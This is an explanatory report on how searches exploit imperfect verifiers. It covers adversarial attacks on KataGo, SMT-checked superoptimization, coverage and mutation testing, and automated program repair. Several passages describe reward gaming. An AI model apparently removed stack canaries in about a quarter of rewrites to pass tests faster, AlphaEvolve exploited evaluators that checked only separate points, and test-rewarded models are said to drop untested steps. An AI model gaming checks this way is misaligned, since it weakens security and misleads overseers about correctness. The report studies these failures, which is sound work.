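The adversary won because of how the game was scored, not because it played well. It took one corner of the board, let KataGo surround nearly everything else, and left a few scattered stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. A human would call the scattered stones dead, since KataGo could have captured them at any time. But KataGo had not yet made its area secure enough for the scoring program to remove them automatically. The area therefore bordered stones of both colours and counted for neither player, while the adversary received full points for its corner.

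Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network always estimated the chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but KataGo won 1.2% of the games. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86. The network's false acceptance rate f was almost 1 on these positions, however rare its errors are in ordinary games.

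### The dispute over the scoring rules

Some Go players objected that KataGo had really won. Human players finish a game by agreeing on which stones are dead and removing them before counting, and if they disagree they play on or ask a referee. Under that procedure, KataGo's pass would have been sensible. The objectors suspected that KataGo had learned to play this way or had been configured to.

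Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play. KataGo receives the rules as an input during training, and the computer rules used in the experiment were at least as common in training as any other set. So KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was supposed to follow. Two further results support the reply. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until all its remaining moves lay inside its own secure territory, it won every game against this adversary. A short search also protected it almost completely, probably because when both players pass in a simulation, the game ends and is scored as a loss under those rules.

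Both sides can be right because they have different aims in mind. The passing trick is a discovery if the aim is to beat KataGo under the stated rules, and an exploit if the aim is to play Go as people understand it. In the second case, the fault lies in the gap between the computer rules and the human ones, much as a proof checker can accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem. AlphaGo Zero used Tromp-Taylor scoring in self-play because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the boundaries are settled, but all its matches were scored by Chinese rules.

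The ban on passing created a new weakness. Sometimes each player's stones are safe only as long as neither player moves next to them, and the right decision is to pass. If KataGo may not pass, it has to move there and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up this situation repeatedly.

### An attack through cyclic groups

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Wu suggested that the network adds up liberties by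 passing information from stone to stone, so on a ring it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe.

The table shows how often each adversary beat the same KataGo network without the ban on passing. A visit is one position that KataGo's search examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at about 128 visits or more.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing attack wins | Cyclic attack wins |
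|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 visits | 15% to 88%, depending on how the adversary models KataGo | not reported |
| 4,096 visits | 0% (the attack already fails at 32 visits) | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | not reported | 82% |
| 10 million visits | not reported | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Search helps against the passing attack because the loss is only a pass or two away. In the cyclic attack, the capture is several moves away, among many other possible sequences. Until a simulation plays out the capture, the search depends on the same network that misjudges the ring.

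Longer search fixes some of the mistakes. The researchers picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had one last chance to win. With the original 1,600 visits it chose a wrong move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary in those games had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072, and its traps took about two moves longer to close. In five positions from games lost to the final adversary, KataGo still chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

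The adversary is a poor player. It ran for a month on a public server, where it ranked as a beginner, and one of the researchers, who was new to Go, beat it. Its wins against KataGo are valid under the rules, but they provide almost no evidence of how well it plays against anyone else.

People can also carry out the cyclic attack without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, lost to him even with 100,000 visits per move.

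### Defences against the attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing cyclic groups. The original adversary gradually stopped winning against networks that used even a modest amount of search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against one of the new networks at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers. The second defence trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new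 adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Attack wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by an adversary trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
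| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with this rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule makes illegal.

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, the separate adversary became almost useless once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attack on the undefended KataGo had kept working. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same took little computing. Attackers that could keep learning remained a problem, and the separate adversary needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it attacked.

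### Why self-play misses these positions

Idealized self-play would leave no such weaknesses, because it converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play scores every finished game exactly, but it corrects the network only on positions that the program reaches, and rings of stones are very rare in normal games.

The passing attack fits this explanation well. KataGo's network misjudged the final score by about 220 points, while the adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on such games, was off by about 2. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions if it trains on them. The vision transformer had a different architecture and trained only on its own games, yet it had the same weakness, which also suggests that self-play is the common cause.

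But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary that used cyclic attacks, and a slightly different ring still defeated KataGo. Beginners can follow a simple explanation of how to avoid the trap. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program trained only through self-play learns a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. They suggest training against more varied opponents.

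Researchers are also looking for ways to find such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for diverse situations in which a given program plays badly, without training an adversary for each program.

### KataGo as a judge of other systems

Researchers also use KataGo to judge language models. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) treats its estimates at 2,000 visits as the truth when checking written explanations of Go positions. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) built a test of Go skill on KataGo and found a correlation of 0.92 between several models' scores and their ratings from games against each other. This is good evidence that the test ranks these models correctly, but none of them was searching for positions that KataGo misjudges. If training rewarded a model for reaching positions that KataGo rates highly, the model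 could be rewarded for reaching positions with cyclic groups that KataGo wrongly rates highly.

*CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, gives an agent at most eight moves to beat KataGo from a favourable position. The agent wins only if KataGo resigns, and ending the game with two passes does not count. This prevents the passing trick, but it replaces the exact verdict of the rules with a resignation that depends on KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning. In the cyclic attack, that estimate often stayed above 99% until just before the capture. An agent could therefore trap a decisive group and still fail because KataGo had not resigned by the eighth move, even though the rules would have awarded the agent the game.

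## Program search checked by equivalence solvers

Unlike the rules of Go, which settle one finished game at a time, an equivalence solver checks whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they produce the same results for every possible input. Superoptimization is the search for the fastest program equivalent to a given one. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, speeds up a program by applying rules that engineers have written. A superoptimizer instead tries many instruction sequences and relies on a verifier to reject those that compute something else.

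The specification is easy to state because the original program defines the right output for every input. But almost all instruction sequences are wrong, so the probability p that a candidate is right is tiny, and the verifier must almost never accept a wrong one.

### The search loop

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EPSO*, describe a superoptimizer for eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. It works on short stretches of code, in a loop that many superoptimizers share:

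1. The search proposes a candidate. EPSO tries single instructions first, then pairs, and so on, so it meets the shortest candidates first.
2. A filter runs the candidate on a few test inputs and discards it if any output differs from the original's.
3. A solver looks for an input on which the two programs differ.
4. If the solver finds such an input, called a counterexample, the search adds it to the tests and returns to step 1. If the solver proves that none exists, the search accepts the candidate.

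Researchers call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The solver is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

The test filter saves time. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, found that their system, STOKE, could run almost 500,000 tests a second but well under 100 solver checks. The filter can safely let wrong candidates through because the solver checks them afterwards. It never discards a right one, because the expected outputs come from the original program. Each counterexample from the solver becomes a new test, and STOKE needed only a few failed solver checks before its tests predicted the solver's results well.

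### A candidate that fails on one input

Suppose the original program takes a 32-bit number x, from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and returns 1 if x is a power of two and 0 otherwise. It adds up the binary digits of x and checks whether the total is 1. The search proposes a much shorter program, which computes x AND (x − 1), keeping only the 1s that appear in the same position in both numbers, and returns 1 if the result is 0. Subtracting 1 changes the lowest 1 in x to a 0 and leaves the higher digits alone, so the AND removes that lowest 1, which is the only 1 in a power of two.

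The table shows the last seven binary digits.

| x | x in binary | x − 1 in binary | x AND (x − 1) | Candidate returns | Original returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000001 | 0000000 | 0000000 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0000110 | 0000101 | 0000100 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 1000000 | 0111111 | 0000000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1100100 | 1100011 | 1100000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0000000 | 1111111 | 0000000 | 1 | 0 |

The candidate passes the first four tests. The solver then finds x = 0, where the subtraction wraps around to the largest possible number and the AND is again zero. No other input breaks this candidate, so a thousand random tests would have had about a one-in-four-million chance of exposing it.

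With 0 among the tests, the search has to find a different program. One that works returns 1 if x XOR (x − 1) is greater than x − 1, where XOR keeps the digits in which two numbers differ. For x = 0, both sides are the largest possible number, so the program correctly returns 0. This time the solver finds no counterexample, and the search accepts the program.

To reach that verdict, the solver treats each of the input's 32 bits as an unknown that is either true or false, writes both programs as formulas over these unknowns, and looks for values that make the outputs differ. It does not have to run all four billion inputs, because when a choice of some of the bits leads to a contradiction, it can rule out every input that shares them. Trying every input would be infeasible for a program with two 64-bit inputs, which have roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs.

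### Equivalent, different or unknown

When a solver reports that two programs differ, it supplies an input that shows the difference, so anyone can catch a mistake by running both programs on that input. A report that two programs are equivalent usually comes with no such check, so a solver bug can cause a false acceptance that nobody notices until the program misbehaves.

The solver may also run out of time or memory before it gives an answer. Fixed-length programs without loops have finitely many inputs, so in principle a solver can always decide whether two of them are equivalent. But Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that floating-point arithmetic, wide divisions and complicated memory operations often take the solver too long.

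A superoptimizer normally treats "unknown" as a rejection and keeps the original code. This preserves soundness but lowers the true acceptance rate τ. EPSO gives up on a stretch of code after ten minutes, and Zhu and colleagues say these timeouts caused most of the cases where a competing optimizer with hand-written rules did better. Treating "unknown" as an acceptance would raise τ but lose soundness, because f would rise by the share of wrong candidates that are too hard for the solver.

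Some researchers accept more false rejections to save time. Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed about 37 hours to compile a standard set of benchmark programs with the superoptimizer Souper. *PrediPrune* trains a small neural network to predict which candidates the solver would reject and discards them before the solver checks them. Together with an older filter, this cut compilation time by 51%. The network sometimes discards a good candidate, but it can't cause a bad one to be accepted because the solver still checks every candidate that remains.

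### Shorter programs that nobody expected

Henry Massalin introduced superoptimization in 1987 with a program that tried arithmetic instructions of the Motorola 68000 processor in every combination. His main example was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Embecosm, a compiler company, recounts that the compiled code for this function was generally considered close to optimal, but that his program found a version with four instructions and no branches. The shorter version doubles the number, which moves its sign into the carry flag, and then computes the result with additions and subtractions that include the carry. Massalin's program did not use a solver, and accepted the first sequence that matched the original on a set of tests.

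STOKE used both tests and an equivalence solver. It started from random instructions and changed them at random, usually keeping changes that lowered a score based on the number of wrong output bits. For a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, it found code that was 16 lines shorter than the output of the compiler gcc at its highest optimization setting and ran 1.6 times as fast. gcc built a 128-bit product from four smaller multiplications, while STOKE's code used a single hardware instruction. A compiler that works by small improvements would not have found STOKE's version, because no series of such improvements leads to it from gcc's.

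In another result, STOKE simplified a routine from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation techniques. The routine turns a into b, b into c and c into a using only logic and comparisons, which helps on processors without conditional moves. The processor in the experiment had them, but compilers still translated the routine literally. STOKE replaced it with the obvious five-line version that uses conditional moves. The solver confirmed that both results matched the original programs on every input in its model. They count as discoveries if the goal is to compute the same outputs in less time.

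The graded cost could mislead the search. One task was to round a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer has a single 1 among its binary digits, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong by only one bit on each test and scores almost as well as a correct one. STOKE's search from a random start failed on this task and on two others like it. The cost had steered the search towards a wrong program, but the final check required every bit to match, so this wasted time without causing a false acceptance.

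*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages share. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate representation, a form of the program between source code and machine instructions. In one example, a function adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to a number depending on its remainder after division by 4, then returns the new remainder. Souper replaced the function with "return 3". After the team sent LLVM's developers a ranked list of such findings, one replied: "Looks like we do lots of provably unnecessary alignment checks." Microsoft's engineers ran Souper on code from the Windows kernel and found more efficient versions of 935 out of 15,846 patterns, though their compiler already had many of these optimizations. They added 40 new ones to Visual C++ by hand.

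A correct suggestion could still be unwelcome. For example, Souper proposed replacing two instructions with one in a pattern that tests whether a number is odd. LLVM's convention is to write this pattern with two instructions, and its optimizer would have turned the shorter version back into the longer one. The search's criteria were equivalence and length, but the developers also had an unwritten requirement that code follow LLVM's convention.

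### What the solver's model leaves out

A solver compares formulas that describe programs, and these formulas usually rely on a simplified model of the machine. Whether a simplification makes the solver accept programs that aren't equivalent or reject programs that are depends on what the model ignores.

Loops are the hardest to represent, because a formula has a fixed length and a loop may run any number of times. Verifiers usually write out the loop's body a fixed number of times and check only that many passes. If the limit is one pass, the solver will miss an error that first appears on the second. STOKE and Souper avoid this problem by handling only code without loops.

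STOKE simplified how its solver modeled 64-bit multiplication because the solver could not handle several multiplications at once. The solver assumed only that equal inputs give equal products. Anything it could prove from this assumption is also true of real multiplication, so the simplification does not cause false acceptances. But the solver could not prove that x × 2 equals x + x, so it would reject a correct replacement of one with the other.

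Depending on how it handles memory, a verifier can reject correct rewrites or accept wrong ones. Souper has no model of memory, so it assumes that a value loaded from memory could be anything. This is safe, but Souper misses improvements that depend on what the program stored earlier. STOKE assumed that programs reach the stack, which holds temporary values, only at fixed distances from a pointer. If a program also reached the stack through some other address, the solver could accept a rewrite that overwrites data still in use.

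Some operations have no defined result. In C, for example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined behaviour, so the language places no requirement on what happens next. A compiler may therefore replace the test x + 1 > x with "true", since it is true in every case the language defines. A programmer who wrote the test to detect overflow then loses that protection.

### Checking the compiler's own work

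Undefined behaviour also makes strict equivalence the wrong property for checking compilers, which may give an undefined case a definite result. The right property is refinement, which requires the new program to agree with the original wherever the original has a defined result and lets it do anything elsewhere. Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that divides x by y, and a second function that does the same except that it returns 8888 when y is 0. A compiler may replace the first function with the second, because dividing by zero was undefined. The reverse replacement is an error, because a caller could rely on the second function returning 8888.

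Alive2 checks refinement for LLVM through translation validation. It takes a function before and after optimization and uses a solver to check whether the change was valid, rather than trying to prove the whole compiler correct. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that running the tool on LLVM's own tests revealed 47 new bugs, of which developers had fixed 28 by publication.

LLVM passed these tests despite the errors. A typical test for an optimization that turns division into a shift might check only that the output contains a shift instruction. Alive2 took the same test programs and checked whether the optimized version was correct for every input. Running Alive2 on all of the roughly 22,000 test files takes only minutes on a fast computer if the solver stops after about a second per query.

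Some of the bugs came from disagreement about the specification. LLVM's documentation was vague about how its conditional-choice instruction treats "poison", a marker for the result of an invalid operation. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings and found that different parts of the compiler used several of them, which caused it to produce wrong programs in practice. A solver could not have decided which reading was right, so the developers had to agree on one. The project contributed eight corrections to the documentation.

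The Alive2 team aimed for zero false alarms, which they call erring "on the side of soundness", meaning that every bug report should be real. In this report's terms, however, Alive2 is an unsound verifier of compiler output, because it can wrongly accept an optimization whose error appears only after many passes of a loop. It also cannot check changes that span several functions, such as copying one function's body into another. Its success message is appropriately cautious: "Transformation seems to be correct!"

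### Wrong answers from the solver, and right answers to the wrong question

Sasnauskas and colleagues found three ways in which programs optimized by Souper could misbehave even if Souper itself had no bugs. In one case, the solver Z3 returned an incorrect answer, and Souper accepted a replacement that was not equivalent. Z3's developers quickly fixed the bug.

More often, the solver's proof was right, but the code given to Souper contained undefined behaviour. Several programs in a standard benchmark suite contain undefined behaviour that ordinary compilers happen to treat harmlessly. Souper used it to save instructions, and the programs broke. LLVM also had known bugs that introduced undefined behaviour into correct programs. These bugs had little visible effect until Souper searched for every opportunity to use that behaviour for optimization.

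The Z3 case shows that a solver is part of the trusted base, and that a search for more efficient programs can run into its errors. If a bug made the solver accept a certain kind of incorrect shortcut as equivalent, the search could reach that false acceptance, because it selects for shortcuts and would use this one wherever it applied. Souper writes its queries in a standard format, so a second solver can check the answers. Sasnauskas and colleagues also suggest using solvers that output a proof, which a small proof kernel could then check. Neither precaution helps if the original program is undefined on an input that its users care about.

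Zhao, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling by Proving*, start from a formal definition of a language, prove what a piece of code does on every path, and merge the steps of the proof into one faster rule, so they don't need to guess candidates. For addition on the Ethereum Virtual Machine, this merges five rules into one. The result is correct if the definition and the tools are correct. The method only condenses the steps the code already takes, whereas STOKE could find a different algorithm.

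### Candidates that a finite calculation can check

In some searches, a finite set of tests can replace the solver. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system that searched for short sorting routines in machine code, found one that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. A routine that only compares and moves numbers takes the same steps on any two inputs whose numbers are in the same relative order. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so testing one input from each ordering proves that the routine sorts correctly.

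The previous routine computed the minimum of three numbers, A, B and C. AlphaDev's version saved work by computing only the minimum of A and B, which gives the same result because the preceding instructions guarantee that B is no greater than C. A verifier that examined the new instructions without that guarantee would have rejected them.

Fast methods for multiplying matrices are even easier to check. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a scheme with seven. The top right entry of the product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's scheme obtains it by adding two of its seven products:

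a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Multiplying this out cancels the terms with a₁₁b₂₂ and leaves the required expression. Checking the whole scheme means doing this for all four entries. For 4 × 4 matrices, each factor and the product have 16 entries, so the check compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with their required values. A computer does this exactly in a fraction of a second, and the result covers all matrices of that size.

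Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, which is valid only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can check these schemes, so nobody needs to trust the systems that found them. AlphaEvolve has also exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points, but it can't do that here because the check leaves no cases untested.

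The check must be exact. Some matrix products have approximate schemes that use fewer multiplications than any exact scheme, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. A search that used decimal approximations and accepted small errors could wrongly count one of these as a record. AlphaEvolve's search was numerical, so its programs rounded the coefficients to integers or half-integers before the final check. An exact scheme with 48 multiplications shows only that 48 are enough. Proving that a method cannot be improved takes a different kind of argument, such as the lower-bound half of the 2026 proof about the matrix multiplication exponent.

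### Speed is measured

An equivalence proof covers a program's results but not its running time. STOKE's search estimated a program's speed by adding up the typical durations of its instructions, then ran the best few candidates and re-ranked them by actual time. Schkufza and colleagues believed their OpenSSL routine was the fastest possible on the processor they used, but the random search could not prove this, and the solver had checked only that the routine was correct.

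Souper compared programs by their number of instructions. Sasnauskas and colleagues used it to build Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, and the resulting program was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, for reasons they did not know. EPSO's programs were on average 24.37% smaller than Clang's output, by exact count. Their average speedup of 6.60% was estimated from instruction timings on six programs, because the kernel rejects most unfinished candidates.

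A search can exploit an inaccurate estimate of speed, as it can any other score. As long as the solver guarantees that the program is correct, the worst outcome is that it is no faster, and timing it will show this.

### Proofs for short programs, tests for long ones

EPSO and SuperCoder, two systems from 2025, verify candidates in opposite ways. EPSO proves every rewrite. For example, four instructions that load two neighbouring halves of a number and join them become one instruction that loads the full number. This is valid only if later code does not use the register that held one of the halves, so EPSO includes that condition in its query to the solver. EPSO stored 795 such rules and checks equivalence again each time it applies one to a new program.

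EPSO's optimized programs must be equivalent to the originals and also pass the Linux kernel's own verifier, which rejects programs it cannot establish are safe. For example, merging two one-byte writes into a single two-byte write gives the same result, but the kernel rejects it if the address is not suitably aligned. Zhu and colleagues therefore added the kernel's rules as another check before the solver, and all the optimized programs passed the kernel's verifier. The tradeoff is that EPSO rewrites only stretches of code with no branches.

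In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) wanted to optimize whole programs with loops and about 130 lines of machine code each. They judged that existing equivalence checkers could not handle such programs, so they used about nine tests per program, with expected outputs taken from the original program. Alex Aiken worked on both STOKE and SuperCoder.

A language model with 7 billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning on 7,872 programs to rewrite them to run faster. A rewrite received no reward if it failed any test, and otherwise received a reward equal to its speedup over gcc's best output. On 200 new programs, training raised the share of rewrites that passed all the tests from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46. Drawing eight rewrites per program and keeping the fastest that passed raised the average speedup to 1.93.

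The 95.0% that Wei and colleagues call "correctness" is the share of rewrites that passed about nine tests. They argue that the tests' 96.2% line coverage reduces the risk of undetected errors; the next section considers how much such a figure is worth. Nobody has measured how many of the accepted rewrites are wrong on other inputs, so the false acceptance rate f is unknown. The reward also encourages false acceptances, because a program that leaves out a step the tests never need will often be faster than one that keeps it. Choosing the fastest of eight favours such programs further.

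The researchers examined what Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that they had not trained, did to the same 200 programs. In roughly a quarter of the cases, it had removed the stack canary, a value that gcc places in memory so that the program can stop if it detects an attempt to overwrite the stack. No ordinary test input triggers this check, so removing it saves a few instructions without making those tests fail. The removal is a legitimate optimization if the program only has to give the right answer on valid inputs, but it is an exploit if the program also has to face hostile ones.

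Whether a solver accepted the removal of the overflow check would depend on the rules it used. If it compared the two pieces of machine code on every input, including inputs that overflow their buffer, it would find that one program stops and the other continues. If it followed the rules of C, which leave such an overflow undefined, it could accept the removal as a valid refinement.

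## Unit tests, and how coverage and mutation testing measure them

A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of such tests checks finitely many inputs, so it falsely accepts any program that is right on those inputs but wrong on others. Engineers judge a suite mainly by its coverage, which is the share of the program that the tests run, and its mutation score, which is the share of small, deliberately introduced errors that the tests detect.

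### Coverage

Suppose a shop ships free to members and to anyone who orders for 50 euros or more. Other customers pay a tenth of the order's total, but at least 2 euros. Totals are whole euros. A programmer writes this function:

```
def fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50 or member:
        return 0
    if total < 20:
        return 2
    return total / 10
```

The programmer then tests it with five orders:

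| Order total | Member | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | no | 0 |
| 60 | yes | 0 |
| 30 | yes | 0 |
| 30 | no | 3 |
| 10 | no | 2 |

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Here it is 100%, because the three non-members' orders alone reach all three `return` lines. Branch coverage is the share of the true and false outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests produce. It is also 100%, because each `if` is true for some orders and false for others. Branch coverage is stricter when an `if` only adds a step, because tests in which that `if` is always true run every line but never skip the step.

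Condition coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the individual conditions within a decision. The first `if` joins two conditions. The strictest version of the measure requires every combination of condition outcomes, which takes 2ⁿ tests for n conditions. The first four orders supply all four combinations.

Suppose the programmer had typed `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. A non-member who orders for exactly 50 euros would pay 5 euros instead of nothing, but all five tests would pass and all three kinds of coverage would stay at 100%. The tests run the faulty comparison, but never on an order for which the fault changes the answer. A test that calls the function and ignores the result also adds as much coverage as one that compares the result with the right fee.

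Random tests would probably miss this error too. If a fault affects a share ε of the inputs, k random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. If order totals are whole euros from 1 to 1,000 and half the orders come from non-members, the wrong comparison affects one order in 2,000, so a thousand random orders miss it 61% of the time. One test with a non-member's order for exactly 50 euros always catches it.

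### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite would detect an error. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on each. The suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The table shows eight mutants of the correct function.

| Change | Effect | The five tests |
|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | Non-members pay on an order of exactly 50 | miss it |
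| `total >= 50` becomes `total < 50` | Small orders ship free, large ones do not | detect it |
| `or` becomes `and` | Only members with large orders ship free | detect it |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Free shipping costs 1 euro | detect it |
| `total < 20` becomes `total <= 20` | None, because a tenth of 20 is 2 | cannot detect it |
| `total < 20` becomes `total > 20` | The minimum fee applies to the wrong orders | detect it |
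| `return 2` becomes `return 3` | The minimum fee is 3 euros | detect it |
| `total / 10` becomes `total * 10` | The fee is a hundred times too high | detect it |

The fifth mutant gives the same fee as the original for every order, so no test can detect it. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. The tests detect six of the other seven, for a mutation score of 86%. The programmer can use the missed mutant to choose a sixth test, a non-member's order of 50 euros, which raises the score to 100%.

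Leaving out equivalent mutants requires identifying them, and no procedure can do this for all programs. An equivalence solver could do it for a function as short as this one. For large programs, researchers often treat every mutant that the full test suite misses as equivalent, which also leaves out mutants that the suite should have caught.

A score of 100% applies only to the mutants the tool made. A program that uses 15 instead of 20 in the second `if` passes all six tests but charges 1.70 euros instead of 2 on an order of 17 euros. A stored table of the six answers also passes all six. Mutants are close to the right program, like a careless programmer's mistakes, but an optimizer may submit any program that passes.

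### Do the two measures predict the detection of real faults?

Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and detect more errors, so a study has to compare suites of the same size to learn whether coverage itself matters. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected, then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both measures rank the suites identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

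For Joda-Time, a library for dates and times, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was between 0.80 and 0.85 across suites of all sizes, but roughly zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Line, branch and condition coverage ranked suites almost identically, so the stricter measures added little. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage helps to find undertested code, but high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. They measured effectiveness by the mutants a suite detected rather than by real faults, and treated up to 35% of one program's mutants as equivalent to the original program because its full suite had missed them.

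Real faults are harder to collect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers of five Java programs had fixed. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests before and after adding a test that exposes it, which gave 480 pairs of suites. The added test raised the mutation score in 75% of the pairs but line coverage in only 46%. When it did not raise coverage, it detected two new mutants on average.

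For 73% of the faults, the test that exposed the fault also detected a mutant that the earlier tests had missed. Better mutation tools could produce mutants like this for some of the other faults, such as calls with two arguments swapped. But for 63 faults, the team could not think of any kind of small change that would help. A test suite can therefore have a perfect mutation score and still miss about one real fault in six.

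Later evidence is mixed. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who saw undetected mutants wrote more and better tests. It also examined past high-priority faults and concluded that mutation testing would have pointed to missing tests that could have prevented them. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study by Papadakis and colleagues in which mutation scores correlated only weakly with how well suites detected real faults when suite size was held constant. A low score is a good reason to add tests, but comparing two suites by their scores can mislead.

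Wei and colleagues reported 96.2% line coverage for SuperCoder's tests. This means the tests ran nearly all the lines, but it doesn't measure how many wrong rewrites they would catch.

### Automatic repair before language models

Researchers ran searches against test suites long before language models wrote code. GenProg, a 2009 system, repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. It takes tests that the program passes, to protect existing behaviour, and at least one that it fails, to expose the fault. It then deletes, inserts and swaps statements, favours variants that pass more tests, and accepts a variant that passes them all.

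In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches that GenProg and similar systems had accepted. Most were wrong, and many amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature causes a crash and no test requires that feature, a patch can easily pass the tests by removing it.

Part of the problem was the software that ran the tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi's team found archived patches that did not produce the outputs the tests required. Some of the testing scripts had checked only a weak stand-in for the output, and in experiments with the programming language PHP, the patched interpreter was itself used to help judge the test results.

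Later repair tools had the same problem even with intact scripts. One collection contains 1,988 patches by PraPR, a repair tool for Java, that passed every test. Its curators labelled 83 correct and 1,905 wrong, so f was about 23 times the break-even rate f*. Long and Rinard found that in the search spaces of two other tools, wrong patches that pass outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. Enlarging the search space could reduce the number of correct repairs when a tool accepted one of the first passing patches it found.

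Wu and colleagues mention a study that found novice programmers writing patches by hand also fit them too closely to the tests. Professional developers do not always agree on which patches are correct. When 35 of them judged 189 patches, with five judgments per patch, the judgments were unanimous for only 118.

### Enlarged suites for code written by language models

In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold to create HumanEval+, which Stroebl and colleagues later used in their resampling experiments. A language model wrote new inputs, a program varied them to make more, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The project also uncovered wrong reference solutions in 11% of the exercises.

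SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, is closer to everyday programming. A system receives a description of a real problem and changes the project's code, which is then run against the tests that the developers wrote when they solved the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for OpenAI. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited in their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that the project's other tests would catch.

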